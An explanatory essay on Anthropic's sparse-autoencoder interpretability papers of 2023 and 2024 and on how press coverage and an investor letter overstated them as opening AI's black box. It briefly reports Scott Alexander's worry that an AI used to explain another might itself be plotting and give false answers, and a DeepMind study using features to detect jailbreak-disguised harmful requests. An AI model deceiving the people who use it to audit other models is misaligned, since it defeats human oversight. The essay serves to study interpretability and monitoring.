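# How Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" results were reported as opening AI's black box

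## What the October 2023 paper found and what it left open

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, is a research paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. It describes a method for splitting the internal activity of a very small language model into parts that a person can understand. Press coverage and commentary presented this result, and a larger one that Anthropic published in May 2024, as opening AI's "black box", meaning a system whose inputs and outputs anyone can see but whose inner workings nobody understands.

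A neural network is a black box even though anyone who has the file can read every number in it. Training sets the numbers in its simple arithmetic units, and no programmer wrote down a reason for any of them. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain these numbers after training by finding the network's internal parts and how they work together.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

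The obvious way to divide a network into parts is by neuron, a unit that outputs a single number (its activation) for each token, or word or fragment of a word, that the network processes. But few neurons in language models stand for only one thing, so a researcher can't simply go through them in turn. Bricken and colleagues describe one in their own model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. Inception v1, an older image-recognition network, has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The paper's title refers to the opposite, a monosemantic unit, which responds to only one thing.

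The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which an earlier Anthropic paper, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, worked out in detail. A layer of *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. So a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This causes interference, since one active feature makes others look slightly active too, but the interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any time. The paper demonstrated the effect by training tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest.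 At 90% sparsity it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example small enough to check by hand. They store three colours in two numbers, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red, made of one third of full red alone, lands at (1/3, 0). Salmon, made of full red and two thirds each of green and blue, lands on the same point, so the point alone doesn't determine which colour was stored. If no colour may mix more than two of the three, salmon is ruled out and every remaining point corresponds to only one mix. Recovering many features from few neurons likewise depends entirely on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active at once.

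In this literature, a "feature" is a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, that ideally represents one concept. Defining a feature precisely is difficult. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and provisionally chose to define features as properties of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

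The Anthropic team tried to avoid the problem by training models without superposition, going as far as models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with the example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one context, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, for an average loss (the penalty for poor predictions) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two contexts, there are always two equally likely options and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. The team gave up on building a cleaner model and turned to decomposing an ordinary one after training.

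### How the sparse autoencoder works

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features at a time. It is a simple form of a technique called dictionary learning. Write **x** for the list of 512 activations that the model's neurons produce on one token. The working assumption is that

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

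Here **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, a list of 512 weights, one for each neuron. *f*ᵢ(**x**) is the feature's activation on this token, and **b** is a constant offset. Together, the directions of all the features form the dictionary.

To get the activations, the autoencoder's first half (the encoder) computes

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

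It subtracts the offset (**b**_d is the same **b** as before), takes a weighted sum of the 512 results for each feature, and adds a constant that acts as a threshold. ReLU then replaces anything negative with zero, so that a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its activation and adds everything up into a reconstruction, **x̂**. Training adjusts all the weights to make this quantity small, averaged over the data:

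$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i |f_i(\mathbf{x})|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more features than neurons could copy its input through and learn nothing of interest. The penalty forces it to represent each token with a handful of features. The feature directions all have length one because the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

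This procedure takes no account of meaning or of what the language model does next. If the resulting features make sense and change the model's output in sensible ways, that counts as evidence, because the training didn't build it in. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak method, because a stronger algorithm might find structure that is present in the activations but that the model itself cannot use.

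The language model was a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, but it had only one layer, while large models have dozens. Bricken and colleagues call it "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and studied its 512 neurons. Robert Huben, an outside researcher who had worked on a parallel study, estimated in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023) that the model had only about 200,000 parameters apart from its tables of words.

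The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 features. Most of the analysis concerns one run with 4,096 features. Of these, 168 were dead, meaning they did not fire on any of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The researchers excluded both groups from further analysis, leaving 3,636 features.

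### One feature in detail

The paper's fullest example is a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, roughly 600 times its share of the data. That proportion is only 25% when the feature is barely active, and 98% above an activation of 5 (on the feature's own scale). Strong activations matter more because they have a larger effect on the model's predictions. Still, Bricken and colleagues allow that the weak activations on other text may mean their features are not quite the right ones.

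The feature also misses some Arabic. In a random set of examples, it failed to fire on the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the") five times, and each time another Arabic-specific feature fired instead.

The feature's firing on Arabic text could merely reflect a pattern in the data, so the researchers also changed its activation directly. When they ablated the feature, setting it to zero while the model ran, the model got worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. They also gave the model the numbers from one to ten, which it would normally continue by counting, and clamped the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model produced Arabic text instead. Setting a feature's activation to a chosen value to change a model's behaviour is known as steering.

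No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the feature does, so a researcher examining neurons one at a time would have missed the feature. When the team checked the 20 texts that most activated each neuron, they found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The neuron whose activity best tracks the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The feature draws on 27 neurons with a weight of at least 0.1.

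The paper similarly examines features for DNA sequences, Hebrew script and base64 (a way of writing computer data as plain letters and digits), comparing each with a simple formula that scores how likely a string is to belong to the category. The correlations are 0.80 for DNA, 0.74 for Arabic, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The authors attribute the low base64 figure mostly to the formula, which also responds to other kinds of code. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked these features because they were easy to check. The four cases prove that such features exist but provide little evidence about the other 3,632.

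### How readable the typical feature is

For the rest, the paper relies on scoring. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random selection of features and neurons without being told which was which. Because a polysemantic neuron can seem to have a single meaning when only its strongest examples are checked, the team divided the range of activation into 11 bands and scored bands separately, 412 of them across 162 features and neurons. The scale ran to 14, and the authors regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

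The gap is too large for generous marking to explain. But there was only one marker, who had a stake in the result and knew both kinds of unit well enough that he could perhaps often guess which he was looking at.

Claude did the scoring at scale. It wrote a short explanation of each feature from examples, then used only that explanation to predict where the feature would fire on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, it used the explanation to judge which tokens the feature would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

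The appendix contains an awkward result from a control experiment. The researchers randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the scrambled version, which had learned nothing. On the test of predicting activations, the scrambled model's features got a *higher* median score than the real ones. Many of them fired on only one particular token, which makes them trivial to explain. The real model did better on both Jermyn's ratings and the next-token test, so the paper's conclusion still holds, but the activation score plainly isn't enough to support it alone. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, later found the same weakness in many settings across a range of larger models.

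The phrase "thousands of interpretable features" is fair as an estimate of what the paper found, but wrong as a count. At least half of the bands that Jermyn scored got 12 or more. If that rate holds across the 3,636 working features, around two thousand are interpretable by a demanding standard, and more by a looser one. But a person rated fewer than 162 features, under 5% of the working ones, and the tests that covered the whole dictionary yield only averages, so many features could still have poor explanations. The figure of "more than 4000 features" on Anthropic's summary page, *Towards monosemanticity*, also includes the dead ones.

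The number of features also depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researchers choose. With 512 features, the autoencoder found one for base64; with 4,096, it found three; and with 16,384, it found many more. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. The authors call this feature splitting. *Towards Monosemanticity* reports that 512 neurons can represent tens of thousands of features, but many of those are fine subdivisions of coarser ones. Bricken and colleagues concede that there may be no correct number of features.

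### Whether the features recur

If the features reflect how such models represent text, rather than an accident of one training run, they should also appear in similar models. To test this, the team trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed, the arbitrary numbers from which training starts, and built a separate dictionary for it. They then matched each feature in the first model with the feature in the second whose activity correlated with it most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. The Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its match.

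*Towards Monosemanticity* calls the similarity between its two models' features "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for", since both models had the same design and the same data. It adds that other groups had reported similar features in quite different models. It takes no position on whether a model is in some deep sense *made of* features or whether features are just a convenient description. Later work has mostly strengthened the case for caution. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. In one large dictionary, just 30% of the features were shared, although autoencoders of the kind Anthropic used in 2023 were more stable. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that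 do reappear carry most of the useful signal.

Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher whose comment Bricken and colleagues published with the paper, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and reported that the core results seemed to hold. A significant fraction of his features were interpretable, and 92% of them were spread over many neurons. But more than half of his dictionary were features that almost never fired. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and he couldn't work out what it meant. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, confirms that such features took up most of the capacity in very wide autoencoders and hindered scaling up.

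The other effort, which Huben had worked on, had appeared a few weeks earlier. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied nearly the same method to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public models with 6 and 24 layers. It mainly decomposed the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. The resulting features were easier to explain than those from rival decompositions, though the advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer of the smaller model. On blocks of neurons like the one Anthropic studied, the team reported "mixed success" because so many features died. Anthropic had trained on far more data and kept resetting its dead features, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

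### How much of the model the features explain

Bricken and colleagues call this the question they are least able to answer. Their main figure is that the 4,096 features recover 79% of the loss reduction that the block of neurons provides. As a hypothetical example, suppose the model's loss is 3.00 when intact and 4.00 with the block deleted, so the block reduces the loss by 1.00. If the loss is 3.21 when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the block's activations, the reconstruction has preserved 0.79 of that 1.00. The largest dictionary raised the figure to 94.5%.

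The 79% figure comes from a reconstruction that uses every feature, including those that nobody can interpret, so it does not measure how much of the block is understood. The authors warn that the numbers call for "a significant grain of salt". The remaining loss probably belongs to a long tail of rare features, which makes each further point harder to recover than the last. In the appendix, they say they consider the percentage an overestimate, because a model with the block deleted is an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, a transformer trained from scratch with a much smaller block reached similarly high percentages. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar shortfall. When they replaced one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of next tokens among which its prediction is split) rose from 25 to 40.

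The team also had no measure of success that it trusted, and wrote that it was to some extent "wandering in the dark". The researchers looked for a single metric for comparing dictionaries, but the most principled candidate, based on information theory, did not track how interpretable the features seemed. They instead relied on several indicators, including reading the features and judging them by eye.

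Using a one-layer model made the work easier because its features act on the output almost directly, whereas features in a deep model act through all the layers above them. Size is another obstacle. For a single layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary 100 times as wide would hold a million features, each with 10,000 weights in the encoder and 10,000 in the decoder, or 20 billion parameters. Many features would be so rare that the autoencoder might need a large part of the model's own training data to find them. The authors thought this could cost more than training the original model, but they were optimistic that an AI company could solve what had become largely an engineering problem.

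Bricken and colleagues say that a fundamental barrier would remain even if the engineering succeeded and every feature in a large model had a good label. A list of features doesn't show how they combine into circuits, the connected sets of features that together carry out a computation, and millions of small findings don't add up by themselves to an account of what the whole model is doing. One option they raise is to hand that work to AI systems, though they say this "may not be fully satisfying".

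## How the October 2023 result was reported

Anthropic published a short summary of the paper for general readers on 5 October 2023, the day after the date on the paper. Two of the earliest outside accounts, a news article and a blog note, drew on this summary. Some exaggerations in the coverage therefore came from Anthropic, and the people retelling it added others.

### Anthropic's summary

Most of the summary is accurate. Anthropic called the model small several times and named scaling up as the next challenge, since the leading models were "many times larger and substantially more complicated". It said it hoped eventually to monitor and steer models from the inside. But Anthropic left out details that would have lowered a reader's expectations. It didn't mention that the model had only one layer, and the phrase "a layer with 512 neurons" suggests that there were more. It also didn't mention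 that the "blinded human evaluator" was one of the paper's authors.

The boldest claim in the summary is that the features are "largely universal between different models", so lessons from one model may carry over to others. The measurement behind this claim compared two models that differed only in their random seed, though many readers would take "different models" to mean models of different sizes or designs, or from different companies. Bricken and colleagues called their comparison "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for". The median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart in the other model was 0.72, so about half of the features had no closer match than that.

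Features that fire on the same text may appear to have different effects. The Arabic features in the two models correlate at 0.91 in when they fire but only 0.23 in their effects on each possible next token. For another pair, which fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, the first correlation is 0.98 and the second is negative. "Towards Monosemanticity" attributes such gaps mostly to noise in tokens that were already improbable, and both "pone" features strongly favour the full stop that comes next. When the team looked only at the tokens that actually followed, features that fired together usually helped with the same predictions. This is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence comes from two nearly identical models.

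As further evidence, Bricken and colleagues compared their features by eye with units that other studies had reported. Their features for base64, hexadecimal code and capital letters resembled neurons in Anthropic's earlier one-layer models, which used a different activation function. A feature for German resembled one that another researcher had found in a six-layer model. Features for Australia and Canada "vaguely" mirrored neurons in a model that handles both images and text, but the team found no clear counterpart to that model's emotion neurons. On this basis, the paper described "substantial universality". The summary repeated this strong wording but left out the sentence that limited it.

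The summary was also slightly more confident than the paper about what remained to be done. In the summary, Anthropic wrote that "for the first time" it felt that the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". "Towards Monosemanticity" is nearly as hopeful, but it says only that a large part of the research agenda would depend on engineering and scaling. It also lists several open questions that seem scientific. The researchers had no reliable way to recognise a good feature, and they saw "enormous uncertainty" about how the size of the dictionary and the amount of data would have to grow with the model. Nobody had clearly shown that the method worked on attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

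"Towards Monosemanticity" leaves open whether a feature is always a single direction. It suggests that some features might be continuous families of directions, which could be why larger dictionaries keep splitting features into finer ones. If so, a wider autoencoder would only divide the same families more finely. The word "next" partly defends Anthropic's claim, because a company can think that engineering comes next without thinking that the science is finished. The claim is better described as optimistic than as false, and Anthropic did apply the method to a commercial model in May 2024.

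### The first outside accounts

The technology news site SiliconANGLE published *Anthropic announces key breakthrough in understanding behavior of artificial neural networks* on 8 October 2023. The article cites Anthropic's blog post as its source and follows it closely, in places almost word for word. Most of the article's mistakes occur where the writer tried to rephrase the post.

The worst of them concerns what a feature is. According to the article, Anthropic's researchers looked deeper at individual neurons and identified small units "within each neuron". This gets the finding backwards, since a feature is spread across many neurons. Anthropic's summary correctly described features as "patterns (linear combinations) of neuron activations". The mistake is understandable, because someone who reads that 512 neurons had become more than 4,000 features might picture each neuron breaking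 into eight pieces.

SiliconANGLE exaggerated the claim about universality further. Anthropic had written that the features were largely universal and that lessons from one model "may generalize". SiliconANGLE wrote that "each one is largely universal across different AI models" and that the lessons "can be applied to others". "Each" is wrong, because many features had only a loose match. But Anthropic had already overstated the result by leaving out how similar the two models were, and a reporter working from its summary had no way to know that.

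The article's other errors are minor. It describes Anthropic as "creating" a blinded human evaluator, as though the evaluator were software, and twice prints "mechanistic interoperability" for "mechanistic interpretability". It also understates the work by saying that with more research Anthropic might be able to control a network by manipulating its features. The team had already done so in the small model, and the summary mentioned it.

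The article also gives the most important caveat near its end, which is that the result applied only to small models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told the site that the approach "has not yet been scaled" and that it would be interesting to see how well it worked on much larger models.

On the same day, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that Anthropic "appear to have made a major breakthrough" in the interpretability of large language models (Willison, 2023, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*). The rest of his short note quoted the company's own description, which included the words "small transformer models". Readers therefore saw the enthusiasm together with the hedge "appear to" and the main limitation, the small size of the models.

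Willison and SiliconANGLE both used the word "breakthrough", which doesn't appear in Anthropic's summary. The word also gives the company slightly too much credit. Bricken and colleagues write that Lee Sharkey and his co-authors deserve credit for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one option among several. They also discuss parallel work by Cunningham and colleagues. Neither group appears in the summary, the article or the note.

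Coverage in 2023 seems to have come mostly from the trade press and blogs. One search for headlines from that year claiming that Anthropic had decoded how AI thinks found none, though some may exist. The closest example from a major newspaper was a New York Times podcast episode, *Peering Into A.I.’s Black Box* (2023), released on 20 October. Its description mentioned three ways in which researchers were "unlocking that black box in hopes of bringing transparency to A.I.", a claim about the whole field. Headlines crediting Anthropic itself with opening the black box, such as AIwire's *Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box* (2024), came with the larger study the following May.

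Some of the most garbled accounts of the 2023 paper came later. Bronsdon, in *A Review of Towards Monosemanticity*, written for the AI software company Galileo, says the researchers studied GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer OpenAI model that the paper's experiments did not use. He also reports that human raters matched 70% of the features to single concepts, and concludes from this that sparse autoencoders "make AI 70% interpretable". Even if the 70% figure were right, it would be the share of features with a clear label, not the share of the model's behaviour that anyone understands.

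### Scott Alexander's essay

A much longer account came in November 2023 with Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He opens by saying that nobody can look inside an AI, then adds "Until now!" and writes that the paper "claims to have gazed inside an AI and seen its soul". The line is plainly a joke in context, though quoted alone it would be the most extravagant description of the research from that year. A few lines later Alexander warns that he might "just barely, sort of understand this".

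"Until now" is more misleading than "soul", because researchers had been looking inside neural networks for years. Alexander himself describes the car-and-cat neuron from older work on images, and OpenAI's attempt in May 2023 to have GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, which produced a mixture of "intriguing results and random gibberish".

The body of Alexander's essay gives a good idea of what a feature is like. Its main example is feature 2663, which responds to the word "God". The text that activates it most strongly comes from the ancient historian Josephus, and when it is active the model is more likely to predict "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla" next. The neuron that contributes most to the feature has no obvious connection to religion and, according to an automatically written description, fires mainly on non-English text, especially accented Latin letters. The example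 also shows how modest these features are, since this one does not separate the deity from the first half of "Godzilla".

Alexander got some details wrong, including what the human check covered. He writes that the team graded "412 real neurons vs. simulated neurons", using "simulated neurons" to mean features. The 412 items were bands of activation from only 162 features and neurons, so his version makes the check look about two and a half times as broad as it was. The paper gives both numbers in one dense sentence, so the mistake is easy to make.

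More importantly, he also treats dictionaries of different sizes as different AIs. He writes of the team's "smallest AI (512 features)" and of a larger one with 16,384, and he predicts that the God feature would split in two "if we upgraded to an AI with more simulated neurons". The language model stayed the same throughout, and only the autoencoder changed. Alexander describes a bigger AI that has learned to distinguish "the" in machine learning from "the" in topology, when the researchers were examining one small model at a finer resolution. Anthropic's summary correctly compares the number of features to a "knob" that sets how much detail the researchers see.

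The confusion fits the essay's central image, in which every AI simulates a bigger AI whose neurons are the features. Alexander took the image from Anthropic, whose researchers write that small networks "approximately simulate" larger ones. But he goes further than they do when he says that in some sense the simulated AI is "doing all the cognition".

On other points, Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten was more careful than Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote of "different models", while Alexander asks what happens if someone trains two AIs "on the same text datasets", and he gives the 0.72 figure. He also quotes the paper's whole paragraph on the cost of scaling up.

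Alexander then explains why a complete list of features still wouldn't be enough. To find out whether an AI is using racial stereotypes or plotting against people, someone would have to trace how millions of features interact, and would probably need another AI to do it. He warns that an AI powerful enough to do the explaining might itself be plotting and could give false answers, a danger the paper only hinted at.

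### The claim that the problem had been resolved

In early November 2023, within about a month of the paper's release, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a far stronger claim about black boxes in a letter to President Biden. The letter laid out the firm's concerns about his new executive order on AI, which included plans for testing models. It acknowledged that advocates of safety rules often point to the "black box" nature of AI models, but asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". McNamara (2023) had endorsed the letter in *Open Source AI* by 3 November.

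The signatories included Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the AI developer Mistral and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, the Press Herald reported. The sentence is quoted here from If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, which also names Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. If Anyone Builds It is an advocacy website for a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, so it has an interest in the matter. According to the site, Andreessen Horowitz used the same sentence in its *Written evidence on Large Language Models* to a UK House of Lords committee.

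A Senate document confirms that the firm was making this argument. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, submitted for a forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023, Casado (2023), a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told senators that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem", meaning the black-box problem. He was defending open-source AI, arguing that thousands or even millions of people can read published code and catch its flaws. But most of what a developer publishes with an open model is a file of numbers that nobody knows how to read, so his comparison with ordinary software holds only if the black-box problem has been solved.

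Interpretability researchers disagreed. *If Anyone Builds It* names Neel Nanda among those who publicly rejected the claim. Nanda had replicated the core of Anthropic's result and went on to run the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who worked on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

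Two of the people responsible for the claim also admitted it was wrong. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter and called the statement "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. Casado conceded, when pressed, that it wasn't true. Neither admission was a formal withdrawal, and to the site's knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory has tried to correct the record with either government.

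Nothing shows that the "recent advancements" mentioned in the letter and the UK evidence included Anthropic's paper, which had come out only weeks before the letter. The sentence used in both doesn't identify the advancements, and Casado cited no research for his version. If the writers did have the paper in mind, they misread it badly, since even the most optimistic line in Anthropic's summary was about a remaining obstacle. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still writing that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", in an essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Black Box Myth*.

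## The Claude 3 Sonnet paper of May 2024 and the black-box headlines

On 21 May 2024 Anthropic published a second study, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). It applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle-sized model in the company's range, which customers were using. The main worry after the one-layer study had been that the method would fail, or cost too much, on a large model. The method worked well enough on Sonnet that Wired, Time and the New York Times all covered the result.

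### What the larger study found

The team studied the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. They trained three dictionaries, of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. So up to about a third of the variation in that one layer lay outside the features altogether. (The 79% in the 2023 paper measured the effect on the model's predictions, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

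The features were much less superficial than those of the one-layer model. One fires on mistakes in computer code, such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero. It fires in Python, C and Scheme, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. Another fires on the names of functions that add numbers, even those that only call another function to do the adding. Many features respond to the same concept in several languages. Many also respond to pictures of it. Because the team trained the autoencoders on text alone, this is some of the paper's best evidence that the features reflect something in the model.

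As in 2023, most of the features did not correspond to single neurons. Of the features the team sampled from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

Templeton and colleagues also found features that represented intermediate steps in a computation. They asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, then switched off the active features one at a time. The five that mattered most to the answer, Sacramento, represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. Looking only at the most active features would have missed some of these, since the Lakers feature ranked 70th. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and some other prompts revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

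### What it left unread

About 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves about 12 million live ones. In the smallest dictionary 2% of features were dead, and in the middle one 35% were. The largest dictionary was therefore about eight times the size of the middle one but had only about four times as many live features.

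The live features also had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the text. The team estimated that a dictionary needs around a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A reader can't find a borough in the dictionary if it has no feature of its own, but the information may still be there, because features can combine. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for New York State would together identify New York City.

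"Scaling Monosemanticity" said it was quite likely that the researchers were "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing than training the model had, as Bricken and colleagues had feared. The researchers also suspected that the model spreads many features across several layers, and an autoencoder trained on one layer can't fully recover those. As in 2023, they had no principled way to tell a good dictionary from a bad one.

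Some features concerned deception, power-seeking and biological weapons, which were bound to attract attention. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into them, since a model can have features related to lying without telling lies. They wrote that the work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety", only that many seem like they might be.

### What Anthropic told the public

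Anthropic called its post for general readers *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, and twice described the work as the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern, production-grade language model. The claim to be first is hard to fault if "detailed" is read strictly enough. The opening claim, that the company had "identified how millions of concepts are represented", is less well supported. The dictionaries did contain millions of live features, but nobody had established that each one stood for a concept. The paper says there were too many to inspect exhaustively, and its general comparison of features with neurons used random samples of 50 and 100.

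Anthropic's post was more candid about the black box than many of the headlines that followed. Anthropic explained that opening the box "doesn't necessarily help", because what is inside is a long list of numbers without clear meaning. Near the end, it added that the features were a small subset of the model's concepts, that finding a full set would be too expensive, and that knowing the model's representations "doesn't tell us how it uses them". It also said that nobody had yet shown the safety-related features could improve safety.

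### Headlines and articles

Steven Levy's article in Wired, published the same day, was headlined "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside". Taken literally, the headline is defensible and close to the company's own "detailed look". Gizmodo quoted a passage from the article that goes further, calling the millions of features "a sort of Rosetta Stone to decode Claude's neural net". That comparison is too generous, because many features are missing and the work doesn't show how they combine. Others stretched the headline itself. DarwinGov's *AI is not a black box and its not artificial*, an essay based partly on Levy's article, makes a flat denial in its title, but its text says only that AI "may not be a black box forever".

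Time's headline said a discovery "could change" the fact that no one truly knows how AI systems work, but the article itself was careful. Perrigo (2024), in *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, reported that the millions of features found were nowhere near the true number, that finding the rest would take more computing than training Claude had, and that their use for safety remained unproven. Chris Olah, who led the research, made the article's boldest remark, which went further than his team's paper. He said that interpretability had long been "on its own island", far from practical safety work, and added, "I think that's no longer true."

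The New York Times was at least as cautious. In the version the Deccan Herald carried, Olah warned that interpretability was "far from a solved problem" and that the largest models probably contain billions of features. The Times added that even a complete list wouldn't fully explain a model's inner workings. Anthropic had written "first ever", but the Times put the company "among the first" to apply these techniques to a full-size model. The article ended with the hope of prying the black boxes open "a little bit".

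The trade press was more uneven. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI interpretability research shines a light into the black box* quoted the company's whole sentence about the small subset and the cost, under a subheading that described the light as only a candle. AIwire had the strongest headline, "Anthropic Breaks Open the Black Box", but its first sentence claimed only that the company "took a big step towards opening that box". The article repeated "first ever detailed look" and several other phrases from the post, but left out the small subset, the cost and the unproven use. It also dropped the qualifier "at least somewhat" from Anthropic's statement that the arrangement of concepts in Claude matches human ideas of similarity.

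GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* also gave none of the limits, though it wrote that the researchers "claim" a breakthrough. It attributed a count of 10 million features to Anthropic's post, which says only "millions". The figure probably came from the Times, which GZERO quotes elsewhere in the piece. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* credited the "first ever" line to the paper, although it is from the post. The writer was about right to say, under the subheading "Breaking into the black box", that Anthropic had made AI's thinking intelligible "to at least a very small degree".

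Much of the vocabulary therefore came from Anthropic. "Black box" and "first ever" are in its post, and Dario Amodei made the comparison with brain scans when he spoke to Time of "an X-ray, or an MRI". The Times attributed "breakthrough" to the researchers, who may have used it in interviews, but the post uses "significant advance" and "important milestone". "Breaks open" seems to be AIwire's own phrase.

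### Later tests of the method

If the features let people read a model, they should help with some task that simpler tools do badly. The usual simpler tool is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one weighted sum of the activations from labelled examples. Templeton and colleagues roughly compared their features with linear probes, using a handful of examples per concept, and the features mostly did better. The researchers left open whether the advantage would matter in practice.

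In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a harder test. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wordings meant to get round a model's safeguards). They trained their classifiers on 4,046 examples, then tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They hoped that a classifier using only a few meaningful features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to fit coincidental patterns in the training data.

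Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts, scoring 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used a single feature couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features it could, and it also handled new prompts of a familiar kind, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The reconstruction itself had lost some of the information, since a linear probe scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts when it used the original autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the raw activations.

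The features did help the team inspect the data. One of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. It worked because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed that clue, and the change helped the linear probe as well, so the final scores slightly understate what the autoencoders contributed. Even so, Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They no longer expected the method to be a "game-changer", though they didn't call it useless. One of them was Neel Nanda, who had replicated the core of the 2023 result.

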